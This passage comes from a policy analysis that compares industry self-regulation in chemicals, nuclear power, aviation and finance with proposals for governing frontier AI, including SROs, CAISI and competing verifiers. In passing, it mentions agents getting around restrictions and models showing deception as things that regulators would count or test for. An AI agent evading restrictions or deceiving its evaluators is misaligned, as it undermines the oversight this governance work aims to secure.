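The industry accepted that the programme needed stronger checks. When the Duke Chronicle reported King and Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative pointed to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the association also required independent auditors to certify each member's management system, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007.

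Certification does not seem to have helped much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a small improvement.

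One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its emissions, not how much it emitted. An earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) also explains that the programme had less to add by 2002, because government rules then covered 75% of its original activities, up from only 13% in 1988.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar design, so the chemical industry's experience is a good reason to doubt that such a certificate alone will make AI products safer.

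### Nuclear power: an industry body with a regulator behind it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect one another's plants. INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026.

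Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. A team visits each plant about every two years. It watches the operators handle simulated emergencies, compares the plant with INPO's standards and gives it a score from 1 to 5. Many of the inspectors work at other plants, so they know what to look for and can take good ideas back to their own plants.

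A company that gets a bad score faces pressure from several directions:

- **Other companies:** INPO reports the result to the company's chief executive, and it can take a persistent problem to the board of directors.
- **The insurer:** INPO shares its reports with the industry's joint insurer, and the results affect what members pay for cover.
- **INPO itself:** It can suspend a member that refuses to improve.
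- **The regulator:** If INPO discovers that a company has broken federal rules, it makes sure that the NRC finds out.

King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. INPO otherwise keeps its reports confidential so that plant workers will speak frankly, though the NRC receives some of INPO's data and inspects plants itself.

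Safety at US nuclear plants improved after the Three Mile Island accident. *Learning by Accident?*, by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell substantially. Most of these outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment. The paper links the improvement to efforts led by the federal regulator, the NRC, whereas Devanney, a commentator who is scathing about the NRC, credits INPO, the industry's own standards body. The data can't show which of them is right, because every plant joined INPO and also came under stricter federal rules.

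For INPO's first two decades, regulators set most electricity prices and let companies recover their costs, so a careful company did not lose customers to a cheaper rival. About half of all American reactors were later sold to independent companies that charged market prices for power, and this competition could have weakened the arrangement. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors, before and after the sales, with reactors that kept their owners, and found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold.

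A plausible explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner who depends on market prices has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns. AI companies often argue that competition forces them to cut corners on safety. Hausman's result suggests that competition is less likely to have this effect when the same failure that harms the public also stops the product from earning money. The NRC and INPO monitored all the reactors throughout, so the study does not show that competition is safe without them.

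### Aviation: shared data and delegated approval

Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to a system run by NASA. Someone who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) recommends similar databases for AI, one for professionals and another for the people AI affects.

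In 1997 industry, labour and government groups formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, as Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* explains. The team looked for causes common to many accidents and chose remedies for each. For example, crews sometimes flew a working aircraft into a hillside they couldn't see. The team promoted systems that warn pilots about the ground ahead, and the FAA required airlines to install them by 2005.

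The FAA reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while industry and government were working together through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. No group of airlines stayed out of the programme, so nobody can tell how much of the decline came from the team's work, from compulsory equipment or from better aircraft. It is still one of the most encouraging records available.

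The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when that relationship becomes too close. The FAA had long let Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, and it added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

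A House of Representatives committee found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who answered reported undue pressure in this work. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if left unfixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash came five months after the first.

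Regulators find it difficult to avoid delegating, because the people who understand an aircraft best work for its maker. The FAA had a law, published standards and the power to ground every plane, but it still relied on employees whose careers depended on Boeing. AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate to the companies they regulate.

### Boilers: the same standard with and without a law

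Boiler explosions became rare after states wrote the industry's boiler code into law, so the code is the usual example of an industry standard that worked. But explosions could also have fallen because makers switched to better steel and welding, and because electric motors replaced many factory boilers. States adopted the code at different times, so a researcher could compare explosions in states that adopted it early with those in states that adopted it late. That comparison would be much stronger evidence than a fall in the national total.

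Steamboats are a slightly better comparison. Congress ordered inspections of their boilers in 1838, but did not specify how to test a boiler or who was qualified to do it, and the explosions continued. In 1852 Congress set a pressure limit, required a water-pressure test and made engineers obtain licences. The historian John Burke concluded in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that deaths on steamboats then fell. Boilers on land, which the law did not cover, kept exploding for decades.

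The comparison is rough because the number of boilers on land was growing quickly, but the same government regulated the same machines twice, and the law with precise tests and qualified inspectors did better. So far, California, New York and Illinois have written AI laws that are more like the 1838 law, because they require a safety framework without specifying what a model must achieve.

### Certificates and inspections at work

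In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. They were also somewhat more likely to report no injuries, but their total injury costs didn't change noticeably. ISO 9001 is about quality, so it may have done what buyers wanted without making workers much safer.

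Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, examined OHSAS 18001, a standard written specifically for workplace safety. They matched records from some of the largest certification companies with US injury data. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, organisations that sought a certificate were already safer than others, and certification made them safer still. Bureau Veritas sells such certificates, but the first finding does little to promote them, because it means that the standard did not cause all of the difference in safety between certified and uncertified companies.

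Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved at 211 American manufacturers after certification. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and where problems could spread quickly from one part to another. Research on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is more divided. In the two studies that Vidovic and her co-authors consider most systematic, one of them by Toffel, certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Another study found a weak effect in the opposite direction.

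These results are better than those for Responsible Care, even though its certification was modelled on ISO 14001. One difference is that the chemical association required all its members to get certified, including those that did not want to change. A company that chooses to get certified may already be planning to improve, so buyers can learn something from a voluntary certificate that they might not learn from a compulsory one.

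The most rigorous evidence in this field concerns government inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not picked. Afterwards, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

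### When a public standard lags

Governments also have a poor record in some industries. In 1991 the Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling, considered requiring companies to run a safety-management programme. Oil companies preferred a voluntary programme, and the agency did not require one until October 2010, six months after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started the worst offshore oil spill in US history.

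The agency had a conflict of interest because it also collected the government's income from drilling. Investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. The agency relied on technical standards written by the industry's main lobbying group, partly because it had too few experts of its own. A regulator that depends on an industry for its knowledge may gradually come to see problems the way the industry does, so this kind of capture can happen without bribery.

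INPO representatives later spoke to the presidential commission on the spill, which had just seen how little an industry's standards could do when the regulator was weak. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that co-chairman Bill Reilly said the commission might recommend a similar body for oil, in addition to strong federal regulation.

### When industry-led standards work

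Companies created Responsible Care and INPO after disasters, partly because they had lost the public's trust. Nash observes that trade associations adopt environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. The two programmes then developed very differently.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 130 to 160 members, and more than 1,000 companies outside | 22 members and no operator outside |
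| One company's accident hurts all | Through the industry's reputation | Through reputation, stricter rules and a shared bill |
| Others can see performance | Emissions were public, but members assessed themselves on the codes | Inspectors score every plant, and the NRC has its own data |
| Power to punish members | Expulsion, which the association never used | Insurance costs and suspension |
| Credible threat of regulation | Rules tightened over time, but nobody enforced the codes | The NRC can shut a plant |

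The Price-Anderson Act requires every nuclear reactor operator to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's reactor. Reddy, a commentator on insurance for AI, points out that this gave each operator a stake in its competitors' safety.

King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial evaluation. The more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance and give members a forum for changing the rules. He also writes that a government report credited the research on Responsible Care with helping the programme to fulfil its promise. The later studies of certification make that hard to believe, at least for emissions and accidents.

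These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are reasonable guesses rather than laws. The accident and pollution studies of Responsible Care suggest that an industry standard is also more likely to work when the harm it prevents would be expensive for the company that causes it.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups have been key to making aviation and nuclear power safer, and that similar groups could help with frontier AI. Both industries had powerful regulators throughout, so the comparison is much stronger evidence for industry bodies that work alongside a regulator than for industry bodies that work alone.

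Frontier AI partly meets the condition of having few companies, because the United States has only about five leading developers, few enough to meet together and know one another's work. But anyone with enough money and computing power can train a model, whereas running a reactor requires a licence. An American body would also not include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

**Shared consequences.** A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict laws and public anger on every AI company. A smaller failure might instead help competitors. While two of Anthropic's models were off the market in June, for example, competitors had a chance to win its customers. AI companies have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act to make them share the cost of one another's accidents. If they did, OpenAI would have a direct financial reason to worry about xAI's testing.

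**Visible performance.** Frontier AI is furthest from meeting this condition. INPO can count emergency shutdowns, radiation doses and injuries, and economists could test Responsible Care only because a law had made companies report their emissions. AI companies do not yet report similar data in a common form. They could count near misses, such as how often an agent gets around a restriction per million tasks. The count would need careful design, because a company with better monitoring would find more incidents and look worse. King and Lenox noted that Responsible Care members might likewise have looked worse because they reported their emissions more accurately.

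The AI industry's own bodies currently have almost no power to punish companies. INPO's power depends heavily on insurance, but a frontier AI developer doesn't need an industry body's approval to get insured or to sell its models. Mitch and colleagues rated an industry-led certificate for AI security medium-low for both the level of security and likely compliance, and rated government-enforced standards high on both. These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews. The researchers also thought companies might take rules more seriously if they had written them themselves.

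**The threat of regulation** has become much more credible in 2026, with three bills in Congress, new state laws and a government that has shown it will stop a release. But the threat has to last to be effective, and the companies know that politicians can lose interest. It also needs a regulator able to recognise a bad model. In nuclear power, the industry body, INPO, has about 375 people and an operating budget of about $110 million, 11 times CAISI's, and the regulator, the NRC, also does its own inspections. An industry body for AI could easily know more than the government office supposed to supervise it, as happened in offshore drilling.

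Companies lose money when someone steals their model or when their product keeps breaking, so they have good reasons to follow common standards for security and reliability. They have less reason to spend money on preventing a user from making a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on strangers. This may be another reason existing safety frameworks are more precise about theft than about misuse.

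Frontier AI today resembles the chemical industry of 1990 more than nuclear power, because it has a similar reputation problem and its codes let each company choose its own targets. Its main advantage over the chemical industry is that it has fewer companies. Governments could fill many of the gaps by requiring common incident reports, making developers share the cost of accidents and giving a regulator enough staff to check the industry's work.

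### Ordinary business AI

Thousands of companies sell or use AI to answer customers, sort job applicants or summarise documents, so no association could watch them all. One company's failure also has little effect on the others. If a shop's chatbot gives wrong refunds, customers may avoid that shop, but they won't stop using their bank's chatbot. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that self-regulation grows out of costs that fall on a whole industry, and warns that some companies will benefit while leaving the effort to others. These points suggest that a general code for business AI would have even less effect than Responsible Care.

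Business AI fails often enough for its failures to be counted. A hospital can find out within weeks how often a chatbot gives a wrong dose, whereas nobody can wait for a series of catastrophes to learn which frontier developer is careless. A regulator could therefore set a limit on the failure rate for each use and check a random sample of companies, as California does with workplace safety. Checking only 2% of 10,000 companies would mean 200 inspections a year, and every company would know it could be inspected.

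Voluntary certificates could still be useful where buyers care about the result. A company that sells software to hospitals may want to show that it is better organised than its competitors, and the studies of workplace safety suggest that such a certificate can give buyers real information. Certificates are less help to people who don't choose the product, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution for much the same reason, since the people breathing the fumes were not the chemical companies' customers.

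## Would an industry body supervised by government do better?

Nuclear power has an industry body and a regulator that work side by side. A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is more closely tied to its regulator. The SRO is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, and a government agency can reject its rules or overturn its penalties. Congress has used this arrangement for stockbrokers, the electricity grid and horse racing. In the summer of 2026 it became the most popular compromise for frontier AI. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, counted Demis Hassabis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick among its supporters.

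### How FINRA and NERC work

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates brokerages, the firms that buy and sell shares for customers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), writes rules to keep the high-voltage grid running.

| | FINRA | NERC |
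|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Brokerages that deal with the public, which have to join | Owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, whether or not they join |
| Who pays | The brokerages, through fees | Electricity customers, through a charge on their suppliers |
| Who sits on the board | Ten people from the industry, the chief executive and a majority from outside | Trustees independent of the industry, and the chief executive |
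| Who approves rules | The board, then the SEC | Industry voters and the trustees, then FERC |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation |
| Where to appeal | A FINRA panel, the SEC, then a federal court | NERC, FERC, then a federal court |

Suppose a broker moves a retired teacher's savings into risky shares to earn commission. FINRA's examiners find the trades, its lawyers bring a case, and a panel fines the brokerage and bars the broker from the industry. The brokerage can appeal, but it can't resign from FINRA and stay in business, because the law requires it to belong. A member of the unsupervised Standards Authority for Frontier AI could probably resign and keep operating.

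The makeup of FINRA's board is a compromise between expertise and independence. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people, with ten seats for the industry. Small firms elect three of the ten, mid-size firms one and large firms three. Each firm votes only in its own size category, so large firms can't choose the small firms' representatives. But the board appoints the public governors, so the public has no direct say in who represents it.

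FINRA keeps the fines it collects separate from its operating budget and restricts their use, which reduces the temptation to fine firms for income. A May notice from the SEC (2026) shows that a change to FINRA's ordinary fees takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, whereas most of its important rules have to wait for approval.

The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of any SRO it supervises (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FERC has less power over NERC's standards. It can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but can't impose its own if NERC's proposal is inadequate.

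### Their records

FINRA's main advantage is its capacity to inspect. In 2011, FINRA and the SEC together examined about 58% of American brokerages, while the SEC alone examined about 8% of investment advisers, a similar business with no SRO. More inspections don't necessarily mean less fraud. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received warnings from at least five sources about what turned out to be a $7 billion fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford, and failed to stop it. The SEC also failed to stop it, although some of its staff had suspected Stanford since 1997.

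FINRA also tolerates many repeat offenders. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They found that about 7% had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. The study doesn't show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, and outsiders could do it only because FINRA publishes the records.

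*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes critics who think FINRA is too lenient. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG had identified at least 13 candidates. SLCG advises on lawsuits over investments, so it may have an interest in finding bad brokerages, but FINRA's failure to label any is still hard to defend.

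FINRA's board has a public majority because the SEC found in 1996 that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. The SEC ordered more independent representation. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that in November FINRA asked the SEC for permission to give the industry a majority again. A board of 13 could then have seven industry governors, five public ones and the chief executive. FINRA argues that it no longer has the conflict of interest behind the 1996 order, because its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee.

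NERC provides a before-and-after comparison of voluntary and binding rules. It began in 1968 as a voluntary council. In August 2003 a power failure spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without electricity. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the council's rules, which carried no penalties. Congress made such rules enforceable in 2005, and the first ones became binding in 2007. No American blackout in the next 20 years affected as many people. This is encouraging but weak evidence for binding rules, because 38 years had passed between the 2003 blackout and the previous one on that scale, without any binding rules.

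NERC has been slow where its members would have to spend money. After a cold spell cut off power in Texas in February 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended that power stations prepare better for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse storm left more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses without power, and over 200 people died. The first binding standards for cold weather took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the first warning. A supervisor able to write its own rule might have acted sooner.

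### What AI companies and the Treasury proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a US standards body whose board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The body would classify models as "frontier" if they scored high enough on a set of benchmarks it chose. At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous cyber and biological abilities and signs of deception. The body would update them perhaps every three months. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

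Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. But the plan gives no date for making the voluntary tests compulsory, and does not identify who would decide that the tests were good enough. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code of practice, as calling for a clear plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory tests. Without such a plan, companies could keep the tests voluntary for years by arguing that the tests needed more work.

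Google published a more cautious version three weeks earlier, in June, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Its proposed frontier AI regulatory organisation would first check procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework, hire a professional audit firm once a year to check that it had followed the framework, and confirm this to the organisation before releasing a major model. Developers could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would stay confidential. As described earlier, a company can pass an audit of its own promises by promising little. Google expects audits against common standards to follow once those standards exist.

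Google's precedents are also weaker analogies than they seem. Google lists the American Medical Association alongside FINRA and NERC, but doctors don't have to join the association, and it doesn't license them.

OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, relies on a government office rather than an SRO. Congress would make CAISI permanent, and its tests would be compulsory. The tests could not stop a release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. CAISI would also certify outside assessors to examine developers periodically, including the models they use only internally. Federal agencies could not use a frontier model that had not been evaluated, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

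Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains that such an agency could block a dangerous model from its first day.

The plan with the closest ties to government lasted the shortest time. In July, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. They said AI companies and Wall Street would both help set its standards (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials then drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization, but the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

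| Proposal | Who writes the standards | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The new body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass | Mostly AI companies |
| Google | The new body | Companies, with yearly audits by firms they hire | Unclear | AI companies |
| OpenAI | CAISI, with companies' help | CAISI and assessors it certifies | Nobody | Taxpayers, and developers for their audits |
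| Amodei | A federal agency | Outside testers | The agency, from the start | Presumably taxpayers |
| Treasury-backed plan | A new body, with AI and finance companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thomas | An SRO, or its supervisor if it fails to act | The SRO's staff | The SRO; its supervisor can also suspend a released model | Buyers of computing power |

The proposals would lead to very different outcomes for the same model. Suppose tests show that a new model triples a novice's success at planning a biological attack. Amodei's agency could block the model immediately, while Hassabis's body could do so only if the compulsory stage had begun. OpenAI's plan would make the result public but let the company decide whether to block the model.

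### Thomas's design, step by step

Mark Thomas, a recent law graduate who has worked at the Office of Management and Budget, published the most detailed plan in July.

Every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join the industry body. The supervising agency would later replace this threshold with a test of what models can do. Thomas gives the agency that job because existing members could otherwise set the membership rules to suit themselves. The agency could also add a company that had clearly arranged its training to stay below the threshold.

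Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of each group. On a board of 12 independent and ten industry governors, a candidate would need at least seven independent votes and six industry votes. The rule would keep out people whom the industry doesn't respect, but it would also let five industry governors block any candidate known for criticising AI companies.

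The SRO's staff would draft the rules, and none would take effect until the agency approved it. The agency could also request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. Suppose the agency asked for a limit on the help AI systems can give with biological weapons, due within six months, and the SRO proposed letting each company choose its own limit. The agency could reject that proposal and impose a common limit. Knowing this, companies would have good reason to propose a serious limit themselves.

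The threat works only if the agency can carry it out. Thomas would build the agency from part of CAISI, whose current budget is $10 million. An SRO could safely ignore the agency's deadline if nobody there were able to write the rule, or if the president had told the agency not to write it.

**Enforcement.** Examiners would follow a model from the choice of training data to its use after release. Models that a company used only internally would also have to pass the tests, which would fill a large gap in current practice. A company could appeal a finding to the SRO's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. The agency could punish companies directly and could also punish the SRO for neglecting its duty.

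Companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $500 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise $500 million, 50 times CAISI's budget. A large budget would matter because Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. No single AI developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. Some of the largest sellers of computing power, including Google, also build frontier models, but legal upper and lower limits on the levy would prevent them from underfunding the SRO.

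Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but argues that it never has. No agency has all of them, but some already have a few. The Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from company fees, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by payments from banks and pays its staff more than the ordinary federal scale. An agency funded by a levy is therefore a more realistic alternative than Thomas suggests, although it seems unlikely to offer million-dollar salaries.

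The full plan needs a law. Thomas suggests that, until one is passed, the president sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which can protect approved agreements between companies from antitrust claims.

### Who would the body serve?

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but not all of it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, published by the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The 2008 financial crisis gives this warning some weight, because it happened even though FINRA worked alongside the SEC, bank supervisors and laws that let investors sue. AI has far fewer of these other protections, so an SRO would have to do more with less support.

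Finance also shows that supervision can grow. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had left gaps, and how the agency gradually took over many decisions. Cato accepts that some of this was justified, because a self-regulatory organisation can fine a firm or shut it out of its market. Weak supervision of an AI industry body might likewise be strengthened later. But Congress widened the SEC's powers 37 years after it had authorised such bodies for brokers, and it may not have that long with AI.

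A more specific worry is that companies would pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities given the top grade by the rating agency Moody's in 2006 were later downgraded. Nguyen and colleagues call this arrangement the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

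A bank could take its business to a more generous rating agency, and a developer could do the same with audit firms under Google's plan. A company can't shop around if there is only one SRO and the fee is compulsory, but the SRO itself could still become lenient, particularly if its staff hoped to work for the companies later.

Nguyen and colleagues would go further and divide the work among three organisations. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. Contracts would commit companies to provide both funding and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This arrangement is a better protection than a balanced board, because a board's balance can change, as FINRA's request in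 November shows. But it would need a donor or a government willing to pay for the standards every year.

Defenders of an SRO reply that companies already influence AI policy. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a summary of an earlier proposal by Thomas, argues that an SRO would replace private lobbying with a formal public process. That would be an improvement, but companies could still lobby the government supervisor while sitting on the SRO's board. The range of issues the SRO covered would also favour them. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* observes that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google's proposed body would deal with weapons and cyberattacks, and leave jobs, privacy and children's safety to other laws.

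### Secrets, foreign companies and open models

An AI regulator would hold more dangerous information than FINRA ever has. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and that some of its findings would be useful to an attacker. But if the body kept too much secret, nobody could tell whether it was doing its job. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance to publish ratings, give confidential findings to the developer and share classified details only with officials who have clearance. Google's plan is much less open, because the full audit reports would go only to the new organisation. FINRA, by contrast, lets any customer look up a broker's disciplinary record.

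Foreign companies are harder to regulate. Under Thomas's plan, they would have to follow the SRO's rules without a vote, and American cloud services could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. Foreign firms that list their shares in New York normally accept similar terms, but the arrangement would make other governments less likely to accept the SRO's judgements as neutral.

For open-weight models, the agency would keep a public list of versions that had passed its tests. Businesses could use only those versions, and would have to swear that they had not weakened the safeguards. A hospital would probably obey, but somebody planning an attack would ignore the list and download the model from abroad. Thomas accepts that the rules would cover businesses better than individuals, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That may be right for accidents,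 but much less so for deliberate misuse, which takes only one person.

### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution restricts how much power Congress can give to a private body. Under what lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may, roughly, help to regulate as long as a public body makes the final decisions. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed prices but a public commission could change them.

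Courts have recently applied the doctrine more strictly. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind the horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the commission that power. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the decision.

Stopping a company from releasing its main model is a little like expelling a brokerage. If a court agreed, an AI body's refusal might not take effect until the supervisor had reviewed it, and the company could release the model in the meantime. Congress could prevent this by making every release illegal until a public official approved it. That rule would be easier to defend in court, but it would be the kind of licensing that supporters of an SRO hoped to avoid.

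The law professor Kevin Frazier sees the government's lack of expertise and slow procedures as a serious argument for delegating power to private experts, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). But he considers the argument incomplete, because this kind of regulation has failed repeatedly and its advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

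Political independence makes the problem worse. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president has been able to dismiss the heads of almost any federal agency. Thomas therefore wants only the SRO's board to be able to remove its members. But the more power a private board has, and the less elected officials control it, the easier it is to argue that Congress has given away too much.

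Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, would avoid a federal supervisor and follow the model of international accounting standards. Accountants' associations wrote those standards from 1973 until 2001, when a separate board took over. Its full-time members had given up their jobs in the industry. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards. This is an impressive record for a private body, but the standards bind companies because governments made them compulsory. AI standards set this way would also need someone to make them compulsory.

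### Competing verifiers instead of one body

An SRO has no competitor, so it has little reason to find cheaper or better tests. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the required outcomes and license private verifiers to check that companies met them. Each company would have to hire a verifier, and the verifiers would compete on their methods.

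Suppose the government required a dosing chatbot to give no more than one dangerous answer in 10,000. One verifier might have pharmacists read a sample of real conversations every week, and another might use an AI system to search all of them. If the second method found more errors for less money, hospitals and chatbot makers would both benefit, and the verifier could use it without first getting a committee's approval. Elected officials would still set the limit, which answers part of the objection to letting private bodies make value judgments.

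Chatbot makers might hire whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy, as factories in Gujarat and banks before 2008 apparently did. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to watch the verifiers and withdraw their licences. For each verifier, the government could draw 30,000 answers at random from the chatbots that verifier had approved. If those chatbots gave dangerous answers at the highest rate the law allowed, it should find about three. If it found two from one verifier's chatbots and 15 from another's, it would have good reason to investigate the second verifier.

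This check fails for catastrophes because they are too rare to show which verifiers are careless. A verifier that approved a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster would look blameless 99 times out of 100. Competition could then reward the least demanding verifier, and the government would learn of the mistake only after a disaster. An SRO would also have difficulty measuring rare risks, but its members could not avoid a demanding test by hiring a different verifier. Frontier AI also has too few developers and qualified evaluators for a market in verification to work.
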